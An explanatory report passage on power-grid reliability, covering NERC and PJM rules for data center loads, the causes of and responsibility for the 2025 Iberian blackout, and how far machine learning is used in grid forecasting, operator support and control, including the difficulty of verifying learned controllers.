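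FERC wanted more certainty than voluntary timelines could give. Its *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), issued six days before the largest Virginia event, set NERC deadlines of 31 December 2026 for its first standards and 1 March 2027 for a plan for the next ones. The first three drafts passed their final ballot in October (Patel, 2026, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*), and NERC submitted its proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

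*NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026), a presentation by an ERCOT engineer, describes the August drafts. CLO-001 would require data center owners to supply their settings for tripping, ride-through and recovery, and update the data at least every 13 months and after certain changes. CLO-002 would require them to follow grid operators' instructions. CLO-003 would require recording equipment at each site and a process for developing protection settings.

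The rules would apply to sites of 50 MW or more connected at 100 kV or above, according to Walton (2026) in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*. In May, NERC had been considering lower thresholds of 20 MW and 60 kV. The higher thresholds spare smaller companies the work of complying, but 30 sites of 40 MW with the same counting rule could still disconnect 1,200 MW of demand at once.

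The first standards would not oblige data centers to stay connected. NERC expects to add ride-through requirements in 2027. PJM acted sooner, partly because FERC raised the matter in an order of 18 June. According to PJM (2026), FERC was concerned that PJM's tariff, which sets its terms of service, had no ride-through requirement for large loads. PJM's November filing would require new computing loads of 50 MW or more to ride through normal faults as a condition of connection. Existing sites would generally have a year to comply. PJM (2026) put its existing large computing load at about 10 GW and forecast additions of up to 30 GW by 2030. It also stated that the rule would have reduced the effects of the July event if data centers had been following it.

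### Finding the settings, testing them and getting them changed

A register of settings would have exposed the counting rules in South Australia and Virginia if it had included them alongside the usual curve of voltage against time. Each rule consists of a number and a time limit, so a register could record it. The curve alone is not enough, because a plant can satisfy it for any single dip and still disconnect at the third. The register should also record software versions, since two trains of the same model behaved differently after the same shutdown.

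Utilities should share their own settings too. Savalia asks them to publish how their lines reconnect after a fault, because a data center engineer cannot coordinate with an undisclosed sequence. Publishing everything could help an attacker, but utilities could instead share the reconnection times with the customers on each circuit.

Even a complete register would not have revealed the swings at Hornsea, which came from the control system and the grid acting on each other. Predicting them would have required a model of both, checked against real disturbances. CLO-001 would require owners to show that the adjustable values in a model match those in the installed equipment. That would catch a wrong value but not missing logic. For Virginia, a stronger test would be to feed the six recorded dips into the model and see whether about 1,260 MW of load disconnects at the third. According to Meier,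 the group advising NERC on large loads plans to propose a separate standard covering this kind of validation and the reporting of unexpected disconnections.

Planners can also assume the worst until an owner provides evidence. According to POWER Magazine, ERCOT's guidance is to model doubtful sites as disconnecting when voltage stays below 75 percent for 20 milliseconds, and staying off for the rest of the simulation. In the Virginia case, this assumption would have predicted a large loss, though at the first dip rather than the third. It also gives owners a reason to share their real settings, because it makes their sites look harder to connect.

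Past events can test a model only under conditions that have already occurred. A model that perfectly reproduced the low voltages of 2024 might still have failed to predict that the second group of data centers would disconnect in 2026 because the voltage was too high. Smaller disturbances help fill such gaps if recorders are in place and somebody compares the recordings with the model's predictions.

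Knowing about a bad setting is of limited use if nobody can require the owner to change it. NERC had identified the inverter problem by June 2017, yet plants were still disconnecting during ordinary faults seven years later. The South Australian owners acted quickly, but only after the whole state had lost power. An owner pays for new software or equipment, while most of the benefit goes to everyone else on the grid, so advice alone will often fail. Some existing equipment cannot ride through a fault at any setting, and Savalia expects some changes to take years. A rule can allow for both with deadlines and documented exemptions, as the standard for solar and wind plants does.

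Grid operators can protect the grid against incorrect settings before owners fix them. In its May alert, NERC asked planners to identify faults that could make many data centers disconnect at the same time, and to tell the organizations that balance the grid how much load could be lost. The N-1 study of a single 230 kV line in Northern Virginia would then have to include the loss of nearly 4,000 MW of demand as well as the line.

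## Why could neither operators nor automatic defences stop the 2025 Iberian blackout?

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their electricity in about 90 seconds. More than 50 million people had no power, in parts of Spain for as long as 16 hours. Generators disconnected when the grid needed them, as in California and South Australia, but this time mainly because the voltage was too high. It was Europe's first blackout of that kind. ENTSO-E set up a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators to investigate. The panel's press summary, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), attributes the blackout to several interacting factors.

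### Two oscillations and a successful response

Wind and solar plants supplied about 70 percent of Spain's generation that morning, mostly from the southwest, and Spain was exporting up to 5 GW. Voltage became more variable from about 9:00. Shortly after 10:30, according to the trade magazine Modern Power Systems, part of the 400 kV network came close to 435 kV, the upper limit in Spain.

For five minutes from 12:03, power, voltage and frequency in Spain and Portugal swung up and down about every 1.6 seconds. *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) traces these swings to the controls of one wind or solar plant. A slower oscillation followed from 12:19 to 12:22, with a swing about every five seconds. During this one, generators in Spain and Portugal swung against those in eastern Europe, a pattern grid operators know well.

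Control-room operators in Spain and France followed a protocol their companies had agreed beforehand. They reduced exports to France and set the direct-current link between the two countries to carry a fixed amount of power. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, also switched ten lines back into service. It disconnected some reactors, which are coils that lower the voltage, because the voltage had dipped during the oscillations. Both oscillations died away within minutes.

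These measures also raised the voltage. Suppose two identical lines share a flow of power, and each produces 60 megavars (Mvar) of reactive power and absorbs 90. Together they absorb 60 Mvar more than they produce. Adding a third identical line reduces the current in each. Absorption is proportional to the square of the current, so total absorption falls from 180 to 120 Mvar, while production rises from 120 to 180. The lines now have a surplus of 60 Mvar, which pushes the voltage up. If exports then fall and the flow drops by a fifth, the surplus grows to about 103 Mvar.

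The protocol helped operators respond quickly to the oscillations, much as written thresholds had helped operators in Texas, but it suited a grid with more voltage margin. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) concludes that grid operators should recheck established procedures for unintended effects as the grid changes.

There may have been a better response than reconnecting lines. In EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), engineers wrote that starting conventional generators with suitable stabilizing controls generally damps such swings better. They asked why nobody had brought hydroelectric plants online, since these start quickly and could also have helped control the voltage. Iberdrola and Endesa, two large Spanish electricity companies, paid for the review.

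### The last 90 seconds

By 12:32 the oscillations had gone and the voltage on the 400 kV grid was below 420 kV.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Large wind and solar plants reduce output by about 500 MW, smaller ones lose 208 MW, and net demand on local networks rises by about 317 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants in Badajoz trip, disconnecting 727 MW |
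| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces trip, disconnecting 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe, and automatic load shedding starts |
| 12:33:20 to 12:33:21 | Protection disconnects the alternating-current lines to Morocco and then those to France |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France trips and the grid collapses |

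The direct-current link kept exporting power to France until the end, because operators had set it to a fixed flow during the oscillations. The relays and plant controls involved followed written settings, not a learned model.

### Why each trip raised the voltage

Spanish wind and solar plants ran at a fixed power factor, which means their reactive power stayed in a constant ratio to their real power. At a power factor of 0.98, for example, a plant absorbs about 20 Mvar for every 100 MW it produces. If its output halves, so does its absorption, and if it trips, it absorbs nothing, however high the voltage is. In voltage control mode, the plant would absorb more as the voltage rose. Conventional plants had to operate in this mode, according to Red Eléctrica's report on the blackout.

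When a plant tripped, the grid therefore lost some of the absorption that was holding the voltage down. The lines that had carried the plant's power also absorbed less because they carried less current. Voltage rose at neighboring plants, some of them tripped, and the process repeated. The three large groups of trips removed 2,010 MW. If all those plants had been running at a power factor of 0.98, the grid would have lost about 400 Mvar of absorption, before counting the effect of the lines.

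The process could start without a trip. At the same power factor, the 500 MW reduction in the first minute would have removed about 100 Mvar. Solar plants can reduce output very quickly, for instance when prices turn negative, and some had no limit on how fast they could reduce it.

Rooftop solar panels added to the problem. Data from two inverter manufacturers showed that many small units tripped as the voltage rose. Homes and businesses then drew more power from the transmission grid, which changed the flows and left some lines more lightly loaded. Neither Red Eléctrica nor the local network companies could see or control most of these units.

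*The Iberian Blackout* (2025) reproduces the event, with the same loop, in a simplified model of a standard test grid, which suggests that it does not depend on some peculiarity of the Spanish network. In Portugal, wind and solar plants above 1 MW help control the voltage, and no generation tripped before 12:33:18. Portugal lost power only because Spain did. This suggests that the voltage control helped, but the comparison is not a controlled test because Portugal's grid is smaller and has a different mix of plants.

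### The reactors that operators had to switch by hand

At 12:32, about 58 percent of Spain's reactor capacity was in service. Operators had been reconnecting reactors after the oscillations, which the panel found had helped steady the voltage until then. They could not connect the rest in time because someone had to choose which reactors to use and then switch them in.

The first large trip came 57 seconds after the voltage began its final rise, and Spain began to lose synchronism 22 seconds after that. According to *The Race between Protection and Control* (2026), the panel concluded that manual control was too slow in the last 38 seconds and that only dynamic voltage control could have limited the rise. Dynamic control uses equipment that adjusts its reactive power continuously and automatically.

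Operators had more time to act earlier in the day. A generating unit in Andalusia, in southern Spain, had become unavailable on the evening of 27 April, and another unit replaced it overnight. In the morning, Red Eléctrica decided after security assessments that it did not need a replacement for the rest of the day, according to ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025). That left ten conventional plants to control the voltage, few of them in the southwest, where most of the wind and solar plants were. According to EPRI, this was the lowest number of such plants in 2025. Red Eléctrica called for another plant before the blackout, but the plant could not connect in time.

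EPRI also listened to recordings of calls between Red Eléctrica's operators and the company running the local network in the southwest. The operators said the south had too few voltage-controlling plants and that the merit order, the market's ranking of plants by price, limited their ability to get more. Endesa supplied the recordings and helped pay for the review, so the recordings may be incomplete. Some people in the control room clearly knew about the weakness, but the recordings do not show whether the operators thought they had the authority to start a more expensive plant anyway.

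According to EPRI, operators had already switched equipment manually more than 100 times that morning, mostly reactors and lines. Each action changed the voltage, and operators could act faster than their software could recalculate the state of the grid.

France has automated about half of its shunt reactors. A controller measures the local voltage and connects a reactor when the voltage stays above a threshold for a set time. EPRI cites a 2022 disturbance in Sweden, where a fault lasted seven seconds and 35 devices switched automatically in quick succession. The voltage briefly went too low and too high, but the grid did not collapse. Engineers have to choose the thresholds and delays carefully, because too many reactors connecting at once could cause a shortage of reactive power.

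Automatic reactors would have needed the right settings in Spain too. Near Granada, the 400 kV side was at only 417.9 kV when the transformer tripped, so a controller set to act at 425 kV would probably not have prevented the first loss. It would have had a better chance of preventing the second, 19 seconds later, because the last control-room readings in Badajoz were between about 430 and 434 kV. A controller set to act at 435 kV, the Spanish limit, might have done nothing until the cascade was under way. The 58 percent figure also covers the whole country, and a spare reactor in the north would have done little for Granada.

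### Generators that disconnected too soon

Spanish rules left very little margin between the highest voltage allowed on the grid and the voltage at which plants could disconnect. They allowed the 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV on occasion, but required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they had entered service. This left a margin of zero or 5 kV. Portugal's 420 kV limit would have left 15 or 20 kV.

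Many plants did not provide even that margin. The panel found overvoltage settings below the required level, and some relays tripped at once instead of waiting for a brief peak to pass. Others measured the voltage inside the plant's own network, where it could be higher than on the grid.

The Granada trip shows how this can happen. The relay was on the 220 kV side of a 400/220 kV transformer. At the transformer's nominal ratio, 417.9 kV on the 400 kV side corresponds to about 230 kV on the 220 kV side, which is below the 245 kV limit that Bialek gives for Spain's 220 kV network. Either the transformer's adjustment and the local network had raised the voltage further, or the relay's threshold was too low. Several wind, solar and solar-thermal plants shared the transformer, so one relay disconnected them all, regardless of their own settings. The panel recommended that grid companies check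 that shared equipment like this can tolerate as much as the most robust plant behind it.

The official record does not show whether the voltage in Badajoz exceeded the limit before the first plants tripped or only afterwards. A recorder measured 435.4 kV, just over the limit, when they tripped. But such instruments average over a short period, so the figure may include the rise caused by the trip. The panel also could not establish why most of the plants in the third group tripped. In these cases, a difference of a few kilovolts or a few hundredths of a second may decide whether a plant acted lawfully.

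Several large conventional plants also failed to meet Spain's requirement that their reactive power match a reference value at least 75 percent of the time. The rules did not specify how quickly a plant should respond to a change in voltage, and plants faced no penalty for missing the target. EPRI questioned whether the reference values allowed for technical limits at nuclear plants and for exemptions that some generators might hold.

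High voltage had also received less attention than low voltage in the rules for reporting incidents. Voltage in Spain was above 110 percent of normal for 16 seconds, according to a section of the final report that appears in the blog post *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026). The European incident scale counts high voltage as a violation only after 30 seconds, so the rise that caused the blackout was too short to count.

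### Why load shedding did not help

Automatic load shedding worked as designed. Between 12:33:19 and 12:33:22, as frequency fell, relays disconnected pumps and blocks of customers in Spain and Portugal. But frequency was falling because generators were tripping on high voltage. Disconnecting customers raised the voltage further, because their motors and supply lines then absorbed less reactive power.

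Shedding load earlier would have helped Cleveland in 2003, where the voltage was too low. In Spain it would have made matters worse.

Bialek reports that, according to the investigation, blocking the load shedding would not have saved the grid. By 12:33:19 Spain had lost more than 2.5 GW of generation and was already losing synchronism. The load shedding may have hastened the collapse but did not cause it.

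Most emergency schemes protect a grid by disconnecting something. EPRI points out that disconnecting load or generators tends to worsen high voltage, so an effective scheme would have to connect reactors, order plants to absorb more reactive power, or make batteries charge. Switching off the affected area to save the rest is possible in principle, but EPRI considers it very risky. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that the panel described the existing defences as "not sufficiently equipped" for a cascade of this kind.

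### Simulating more reactive power and more inertia

The panel's simulations showed that larger margins of reactive power might have prevented the cascade. Spain and Portugal would still have lost synchronism even with much more inertia, because the trips too quickly weakened the forces that keep generators in step.

This result matters because many people blamed the blackout on the lack of heavy spinning machines, but inertia does not absorb reactive power. Conventional generators provide both inertia and reactive power absorption, so having more of them online in the southwest could have helped, though through voltage control rather than inertia. The benefit would have depended on the plants absorbing as much reactive power as they were supposed to. Equipment without a large turbine, such as a fast electronic compensator, can also absorb reactive power.

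The finding on inertia looks firm. It is less certain how much extra reactive power absorption would have been enough, because a simulation has to assume the voltage at which each plant trips, and the panel did not know this for many plants. Even if the total had been enough for Spain, there could have been too little near Granada, or it could have arrived too late. *The Race between Protection and Control* proposes a way to calculate how much reserve each location needs, given how fast that reserve responds.

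### What the panel recommended

The final report contains 21 recommendations, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. The table gives the main ones that bear on the cascade.

| Weakness on 28 April | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Wind and solar plants did not respond to voltage | Run generators in voltage control mode wherever possible |
| Operators switched reactors by hand | Control reactors automatically |
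| Operators had too little fast reactive power | Keep enough in reserve and show the margin in real time |
| Spain allowed up to 435 kV | Keep to the European range of 380 to 420 kV |
| Plants tripped too early | Check thresholds, time delays and the point of measurement |
| Rooftop solar tripped on high voltage | Require small units to ride through it |
| Output changed too quickly | Limit how fast plants can change their output |
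| Defence plans responded mainly to frequency | Add schemes that detect and respond to fast voltage changes |

The panel also called for better damping of oscillations across Europe, faster data sharing after incidents and routine checks of small, unexpected trips. It wanted load-shedding relays to detect circuits that are sending solar power to the grid, so that the relays don't disconnect generation by mistake.

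Several of these measures depend on each other. Automatic reactors will act too late if their thresholds are based on a 435 kV limit, and a lower limit gives little protection if plants trip below it. Solar plants in voltage control mode help only while they stay connected. The recommendations are voluntary. The panel has no power to check whether anyone follows them, but it urged regulators to monitor compliance and to use payments and penalties.

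### Who was responsible?

In its June 2025 report, Red Eléctrica (2025) said the disconnections that set off the blackout were incorrect, because the voltage was still within the range in which plants had to stay connected. It also attributed both oscillations to a possible fault inside a generating plant, but the panel treated the second as a natural swing of the European grid. In a press release, Red Eléctrica (2025) added that inertia was above the level ENTSO-E recommends and that the defence systems worked as planned but could not contain an event like this.

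After the panel's final report, Red Eléctrica stated that "Red Eléctrica did not fail" and that the report showed no breach by the company that could have caused the blackout, according to Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026). This claims too much, because the panel said it was not assigning liability to anyone, and the lack of a finding against the company therefore does not clear it. The panel also included one expert from Red Eléctrica and three from the Spanish regulator, although experts from Austria and Hungary led the work.

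The generators' side puts more weight on how Red Eléctrica ran the grid. EPRI described disconnections caused by high voltage as a symptom of poor voltage control across the system, and noted that they had happened before. It wrote that operators did not start running the grid more cautiously after the overvoltage at about 10:30. Solar industry groups pointed out, in a statement reported by pv Europe, that the law had not allowed wind and solar plants to take part in voltage control.

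Many of those plants could have done so. EPRI (2025) found that Spain had required the capability for years without using it. UKERC wrote that Red Eléctrica had recognized the gap and was waiting for regulatory approval to change the rule. The regulator's slowness is therefore part of the explanation.

Both accounts are partly right. Early disconnections caused by bad protection settings turned a voltage problem into a cascade, but those settings would have been less likely to matter on a grid with stronger voltage control. In June 2025, the Spanish government similarly blamed both poor planning by Red Eléctrica and generators that had not absorbed enough reactive power, according to pv magazine.

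Public argument has centered on renewable energy. Maturana and Blackburn (2026) reported that the blackout raised doubts about Spain's reliance on renewables and its plan to close its nuclear plants. Wind and solar plants were part of the loop because of the rule that fixed their power factor. The evidence supports Bialek's view that Spain added renewables faster than it changed how it ran the grid.

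The legal question is still open. In April 2026 Spain's regulator, the CNMC, opened proceedings against Red Eléctrica, for suspected "very serious" breaches, and against the large generating companies. Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026) reported in October that the CNMC expected to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and would leave Red Eléctrica's until last. By 3 December the CNMC had decided the amounts of its first proposed fines, according to El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026). These fines are for minor infringements and can be at most €600,000, according to Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026).

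### What Spain has changed

Spain revised its voltage control rule, Operational Procedure 7.4, on 12 June 2025, less than seven weeks after the blackout. The new version lets wind and solar plants adjust their reactive power in response to the voltage. Red Eléctrica began authorizing plants to do this in October 2025, and further rules on voltage control followed in 2026. The company says it has carried out or is carrying out many of the panel's recommendations.

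Until enough plants have switched over, Red Eléctrica can keep more gas plants running to hold the voltage down, but this is expensive. Economía Digital's *La CNMC castiga a Red Eléctrica por disparar el uso de gas* (2026) reported in November that the regulator, the CNMC, had cut Red Eléctrica's incentive payment for 2025 by 84 percent because the company had used much more gas generation to stabilize the grid and had made forecasting errors. The cut may encourage better forecasts, but it also gives Red Eléctrica a financial reason to run fewer of the plants whose shortage its operators had discussed before the blackout.

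## How fast does AI act on power grids today?

The automatic reactor switching that the expert panel recommended for Spain needs a voltage threshold and a time delay, not AI. Grid companies mostly use learned models for slower work, such as forecasting demand. As of early December 2026, there is no documented case of a learned system making millisecond protection decisions on a transmission grid. A company could be running one without having published it, but the known uses are much slower. The fastest new area controllers with a clear public record, in France, act within seconds and calculate their actions from written equations.

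| Level | Who or what decides | In service | On trial or in development | Simulation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting, hours to days ahead | People, using the forecast | Learned forecasts of demand and weather | Newer weather models | |
| Advice, over minutes | Control-room operators | Few documented uses | Language models and real-time support tools | |
| Closed-loop control, over seconds to minutes | The controller | French zone controllers (not learned) | Learned voltage control in China | |
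| Emergency control and protection, within seconds or less | The device | Relays and remedial action schemes (not learned) | Machine learning to set remedial action schemes | Learned load shedding |

In closed-loop control, a controller measures the grid, acts and measures again without waiting for a person.

### Forecasting and planning

Utility Dive's *Trendline on AI in the Power Sector*, a 2026 collection of articles, describes utilities that already use deep learning to forecast demand and weather. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, listed two ways it was using machine learning: to forecast how much energy batteries hold and how much power large flexible users will draw, and to flag unusual market prices.

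In September 2026 Santee Cooper, a state-owned utility in South Carolina, announced that it would use Google's WeatherNext 2, a machine-learning model that forecasts the weather up to 15 days ahead. Tami Wilson, the utility's chief financial officer, said a one-degree difference in the forecast can shift demand by about 100 MW. Emergency power to cover a shortage can cost up to $100,000 an hour.

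A forecast doesn't directly operate equipment, so people usually have hours to notice that the day is colder than predicted and start more generation. If nobody corrects the error, the grid may have too little reserve for automatic devices to draw on when a generator fails.

Planning is slower still. Walton (3 December 2026) reported in *Machine Learning Curves* that ERCOT and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were working on machine learning for interconnection planning, the study of how new power plants and large electricity users can join the grid.

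### Advice to control-room operators

A NERC white paper from November 2024 on AI and machine learning in real-time operations covered forecasting and tools for control-room operators, and treated AI as support for their decisions. ISON's *AI in Power Systems* (2024), from an international network of grid operators, reported significant research into automated decision support. PJM had run several AI trials, but *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warned that AI's potential "will not be fully realized overnight".

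Two years later, funding and scrutiny have increased, but there is little public evidence that learned systems have gained authority over the grid. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, July 2026) reported that the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission was funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time. NREL, a US government laboratory, has worked on eGridGPT, a language model for the electric grid. ERCOT considered language models promising as supporting tools, but wrote that their probabilistic output and limited context restrict their reliability in critical applications.

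A good advice tool could shorten the slowest part of the human decision cycle, which is understanding what has happened. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021) notes that a major disturbance can set off hundreds or even thousands of alarms, and a tool could pick out the likely cause. But it would depend on the data it received. In Ohio in 2003, a tool connected to FirstEnergy's failed alarm software would, like the operators, have received no alarms.

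According to Cassiadoro and colleagues, control-room staff will accept a new tool only if it is accurate, clear and available around the clock, and if they can take manual control when it fails. Even a tool that met these conditions could not act faster than the person using it. During the Iberian cascade, operators would still have had to read the advice, decide whether to trust it and switch the reactors.

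Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reported in October that AI outputs nobody can audit were also holding back wider use. One expert told her that few utilities would be able to trace an AI system's inputs, actions and reasons afterwards.

Regulators have a similar problem on a larger scale. In September 2026 the New York Public Service Commission ordered utilities to file a complete inventory of their AI uses, because the extent of AI in their operations "remains unclear". The commission's definition includes systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions. The inventory would be more useful if it also recorded how quickly each system acts and whether a person can stop it. Otherwise, a demand forecast and a load-shedding controller could look similar in it.

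### France's zone controllers optimize but do not learn

RTE, the French grid operator, is installing automatic controllers that limit overloads by reducing the output of wind and solar plants across a whole zone. RTE builds less network capacity than it would need to carry every plant's maximum output, and pays producers when it has to curtail them. *Développement d'un réseau électrique intelligent* (2025), a report by the French energy regulator CRE, cites RTE's estimate that this approach made room for 18 GW of renewable capacity between 2021 and 2024. The approach avoided about €1.8 billion of investment, while curtailment cost about €15 million a year.

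The controllers are called NAZA, from the French for "new adaptive zone automatons". RTE had three at the end of 2022 and 15 at the end of 2024. CRE set targets of 10 new ones in each of 2025 and 2026, and 15 in each of 2027 and 2028. If RTE meets these targets, it will have 35 by the end of 2026 and 65 by the end of 2028.

Each zone controller covers about ten substations, according to *New Zonal Adaptive Automaton (NAZA)*, a presentation by RTE engineer Parisot (2025). RTE places these controllers between a central layer, which plans minutes to days ahead and sets their targets, and protective relays, which act within milliseconds as the last resort. The controllers do not replace the relays.

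The method is model predictive control, which uses equations describing the grid to predict the result of possible actions. Straub, Olaru and colleagues (2018), in *Zonal congestion management mixing large battery storage systems and generation curtailment*, developed such a method with RTE and simulated it on the company's data. A related paper, *Robust MPC for temperature management on electrical transmission lines* (2018), sets out the steps for a controller that keeps lines from overheating:

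1. Before operation, engineers choose a correction rule, K, and calculate how far the real grid could drift from the plan under that rule.
2. The controller measures the power flow and temperature of the lines.
3. It solves an optimization problem to find the best planned action, u\*, and the planned state of the grid, x\*.
4. It applies the planned action plus a correction for the difference between the measured state, x, and the planned one.
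5. It measures again and repeats the process.

The action in step 4 is

u = u\* + K(x − x\*)

If a line is hotter than planned, the second term changes the action to bring the temperature back towards the plan.

The simulation used a zone in western France with a 15 MW battery that could store 30 MWh, and up to 30 MW of curtailment at a site called Bellac. If the battery starts empty and each megawatt of charging or curtailment takes a megawatt off an overloaded line, the battery can absorb an 8 MW overload for almost four hours. If the overload is 25 MW, the battery can absorb 15 MW for two hours while the controller curtails the other 10 MW. Once the battery is full, the controller has to curtail all 25 MW. The controller's equations include the battery's limits, so it can plan for this.

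Engineers write the equations, the limits and the cost of each action, so this process requires no training. Unlike a relay, the controller has no single threshold that engineers can look up to see when it will curtail a wind farm, but they can rerun the program with the same measurements and check what led to that action.

The controllers also need communication between substations, while a local relay can act on its own measurements. If a controller orders a 10 MW reduction and the next measurement arrives late, it might order the same reduction again. *Use of co-simulation for zonal congestion management systems* (Giraud, Bonhomme and Rahmoun, 2026) describes two simulation platforms that RTE engineers built to test how zone controllers cope with communication failures. CRE also warned that in some areas too much of the solar power comes from small installations that nobody can control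 remotely, so curtailing the larger plants may not be enough.

GE Vernova advertises its commercial product *Zonal Autonomous Control* as offering fast load shedding and closed-loop control along with AI. The company mentions using AI for forecasting and for grouping parts of the grid to help people understand them, which does not mean that a learned model decides which customers to disconnect.

### Learned voltage control in China

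The best-known trial of a learned controller on a transmission grid took place in Jiangsu, a province in eastern China. Ruisheng Diao and colleagues reported in 2020 that they had installed a prototype in State Grid's control center there. They trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and receives a score for each result. Its score rose when it kept voltages within limits and reduced energy losses without overloading lines.

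The trained program could calculate an action in less than a second, but it could control the grid only as fast as it exchanged data with the control center's computers, which was every five minutes. In Spain, the grid collapsed 27 seconds after the first large trip, so a controller on a five-minute cycle could have missed the whole sequence. Such a controller might have helped earlier in the morning, when the voltage was rising slowly.

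Diao and colleagues tested the program extensively on snapshots of the real grid. These tests are stronger evidence than a test on an invented network, but weaker than a long record of the program operating equipment by itself, because a snapshot does not show how generators, relays and customers would have responded to the program's actions.

### Learning to set emergency schemes

Machine learning can affect a millisecond decision without making it. In the earlier two-line example, a remedial action scheme must trip 200 MW of generation if line A is lost while the lines are carrying 800 MW. At 700 MW it must trip only 100 MW, and at 600 MW or below it doesn't need to trip any. On a real grid, the amount also depends on voltage, which other lines are out of service, and how close the generators are to losing synchronism.

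Engineers usually calculate these amounts in advance using simulations and put them into a table or formula. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, has developed the Transformative Remedial Action Scheme Tool to adapt the settings to current conditions. PNNL researchers studied using machine learning to do this for the scheme at the Jim Bridger power station in Wyoming. A learned model could recommend an arming level every few minutes, and conventional logic would trip the generators if the line failed.

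This arrangement gives people time to check the recommendation, but an error in it can still have immediate effects. If the model wrongly recommends no arming at 750 MW and nobody notices, the relays will follow their settings correctly, but the scheme will do nothing when line A fails, and line B will be overloaded by 150 MW.

### Learned emergency load shedding

PNNL's HADREC project went further and let a learned controller choose the emergency action itself. HADREC stands for High Performance Adaptive Deep-Reinforcement-Learning-based Real-time Emergency Control. One of the main problems it addressed was slow voltage recovery. A fault can make motors, such as those in air conditioners, stall and draw so much current that the voltage stays low for seconds after relays have cleared the fault.

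A conventional undervoltage relay cuts a fixed block of load based on the voltage at its own location. The HADREC controller used voltages from several places and chose where to cut load and how much, repeating the choice as the voltage recovered. Its training score penalized slow recovery and unnecessary load shedding. Engineers had to decide how many megawatts of lost supply to accept for a faster recovery, much as they do when they choose relay settings.

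The researchers tested their methods on simulated networks, including standard test grids with 39 and 300 buses (the points where lines, generators and customers connect). In a 2020 comparison on the 300-bus grid, their training method performed well against both model predictive control and another form of reinforcement learning. The trained controller is faster in use because it does most of its calculation during training, whereas a predictive controller has to solve a new problem during the emergency. But these results come from simulation, and a real installation would also have to deal with missing measurements, communication delays and relays with unknown settings.

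### What the people who approve it would have to check

A protection engineer can look up a relay's threshold, but a learned controller may have no equivalent number. A small neural network with 100 measurements as inputs, two layers of 64 units and 10 possible actions has about 11,000 adjustable parameters. An engineer can read every parameter and still not know at what voltage the controller will disconnect a town, because that depends on how the parameters work together.

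Explanation methods can help. One that ERCOT describes shows how a different input would have changed the output. For example, it might show that the controller would not have cut load if the voltage at one substation had been 93 percent instead of 91. This explains one decision, but the threshold may be different when another line is out of service.

More inputs also make a controller harder to test. A distance relay works mainly from voltage, current and the angle between them. Testing 100 values of each would mean a million combinations, which a computer running a million tests a second could finish in one second. A controller with 20 inputs and only ten values of each would have 10²⁰ combinations, and the same computer would need about three million years. Engineers therefore cannot test every combination, although many could never occur on a real grid and mathematical methods can sometimes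 cover a whole range at once.

An average score is not enough either. PNNL's *An Electric Grid That Thinks Ahead* (2024) reported that a model trained on data from the eastern US grid was 85 percent reliable in its decisions. Human experts also assessed the data, and their scores predicted some of the model's behavior that its own confidence scores did not. The model was not a relay, and newer models may do better. The result suggests that experts could help decide beforehand where to trust a controller, though they could not review each decision within milliseconds.

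Retraining can change the controller's behavior even where nobody meant to change it. A retrained version could cut failures from 100 to 50 in 10,000 simulated emergencies and still fail in 10 cases that the old version handled correctly. The owner would therefore have to rerun the old cases, compare the results one by one and approve each version separately. This would be a regular task under the Jiangsu design, which included periodic retraining during operation. An owner can also freeze the model, but the grid may then change while the model stays the same, as happens with a relay setting.

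A company that installs one model at hundreds of sites may repeat the same error at all of them. Requiring two of three relays to agree would not help if all three ran the same model on the same measurements. Conventional devices can have this problem too, as when the Virginia data centers all switched to backup power after three voltage disturbances.

### Can learning correct what fixed settings get wrong?

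The best argument for learned control is that ordinary settings stay fixed as the grid changes. The relays at Beck disconnected healthy lines in 1965 because the power flow had grown since 1963. PNNL warns that the spread of renewable energy has caused new grid behavior that strains existing relay settings and could lead to cascades. A controller that used more measurements could, in principle, detect these conditions and respond differently.

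Owners have also misunderstood conventional devices that they could have inspected. FirstEnergy's zone 3 relay, the Californian inverters and the South Australian wind turbines all followed written settings. Nobody had predicted how the conventional control software at the Hornsea wind farm would respond to a small disturbance. Even when a setting is readable, people may not have read it or understood its effect on the rest of the grid.

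A numerical setting is easier to correct than a learned controller. After the South Australian blackout, wind farm owners could find the limit on voltage dips and raise it. They might have had to retrain a learned controller and then check that its behavior had not become worse in other situations.

A controller trained by machine learning might not have prevented that blackout. AEMO's models left out the limit on dips, so a controller trained on them would have learned that the wind farms would stay connected. In Spain, a controller trained only on past European blackouts would have had no example of a cascade caused by high voltage. Simulation could have supplied examples, but only if somebody had thought to include them and had known roughly when the plants would trip.

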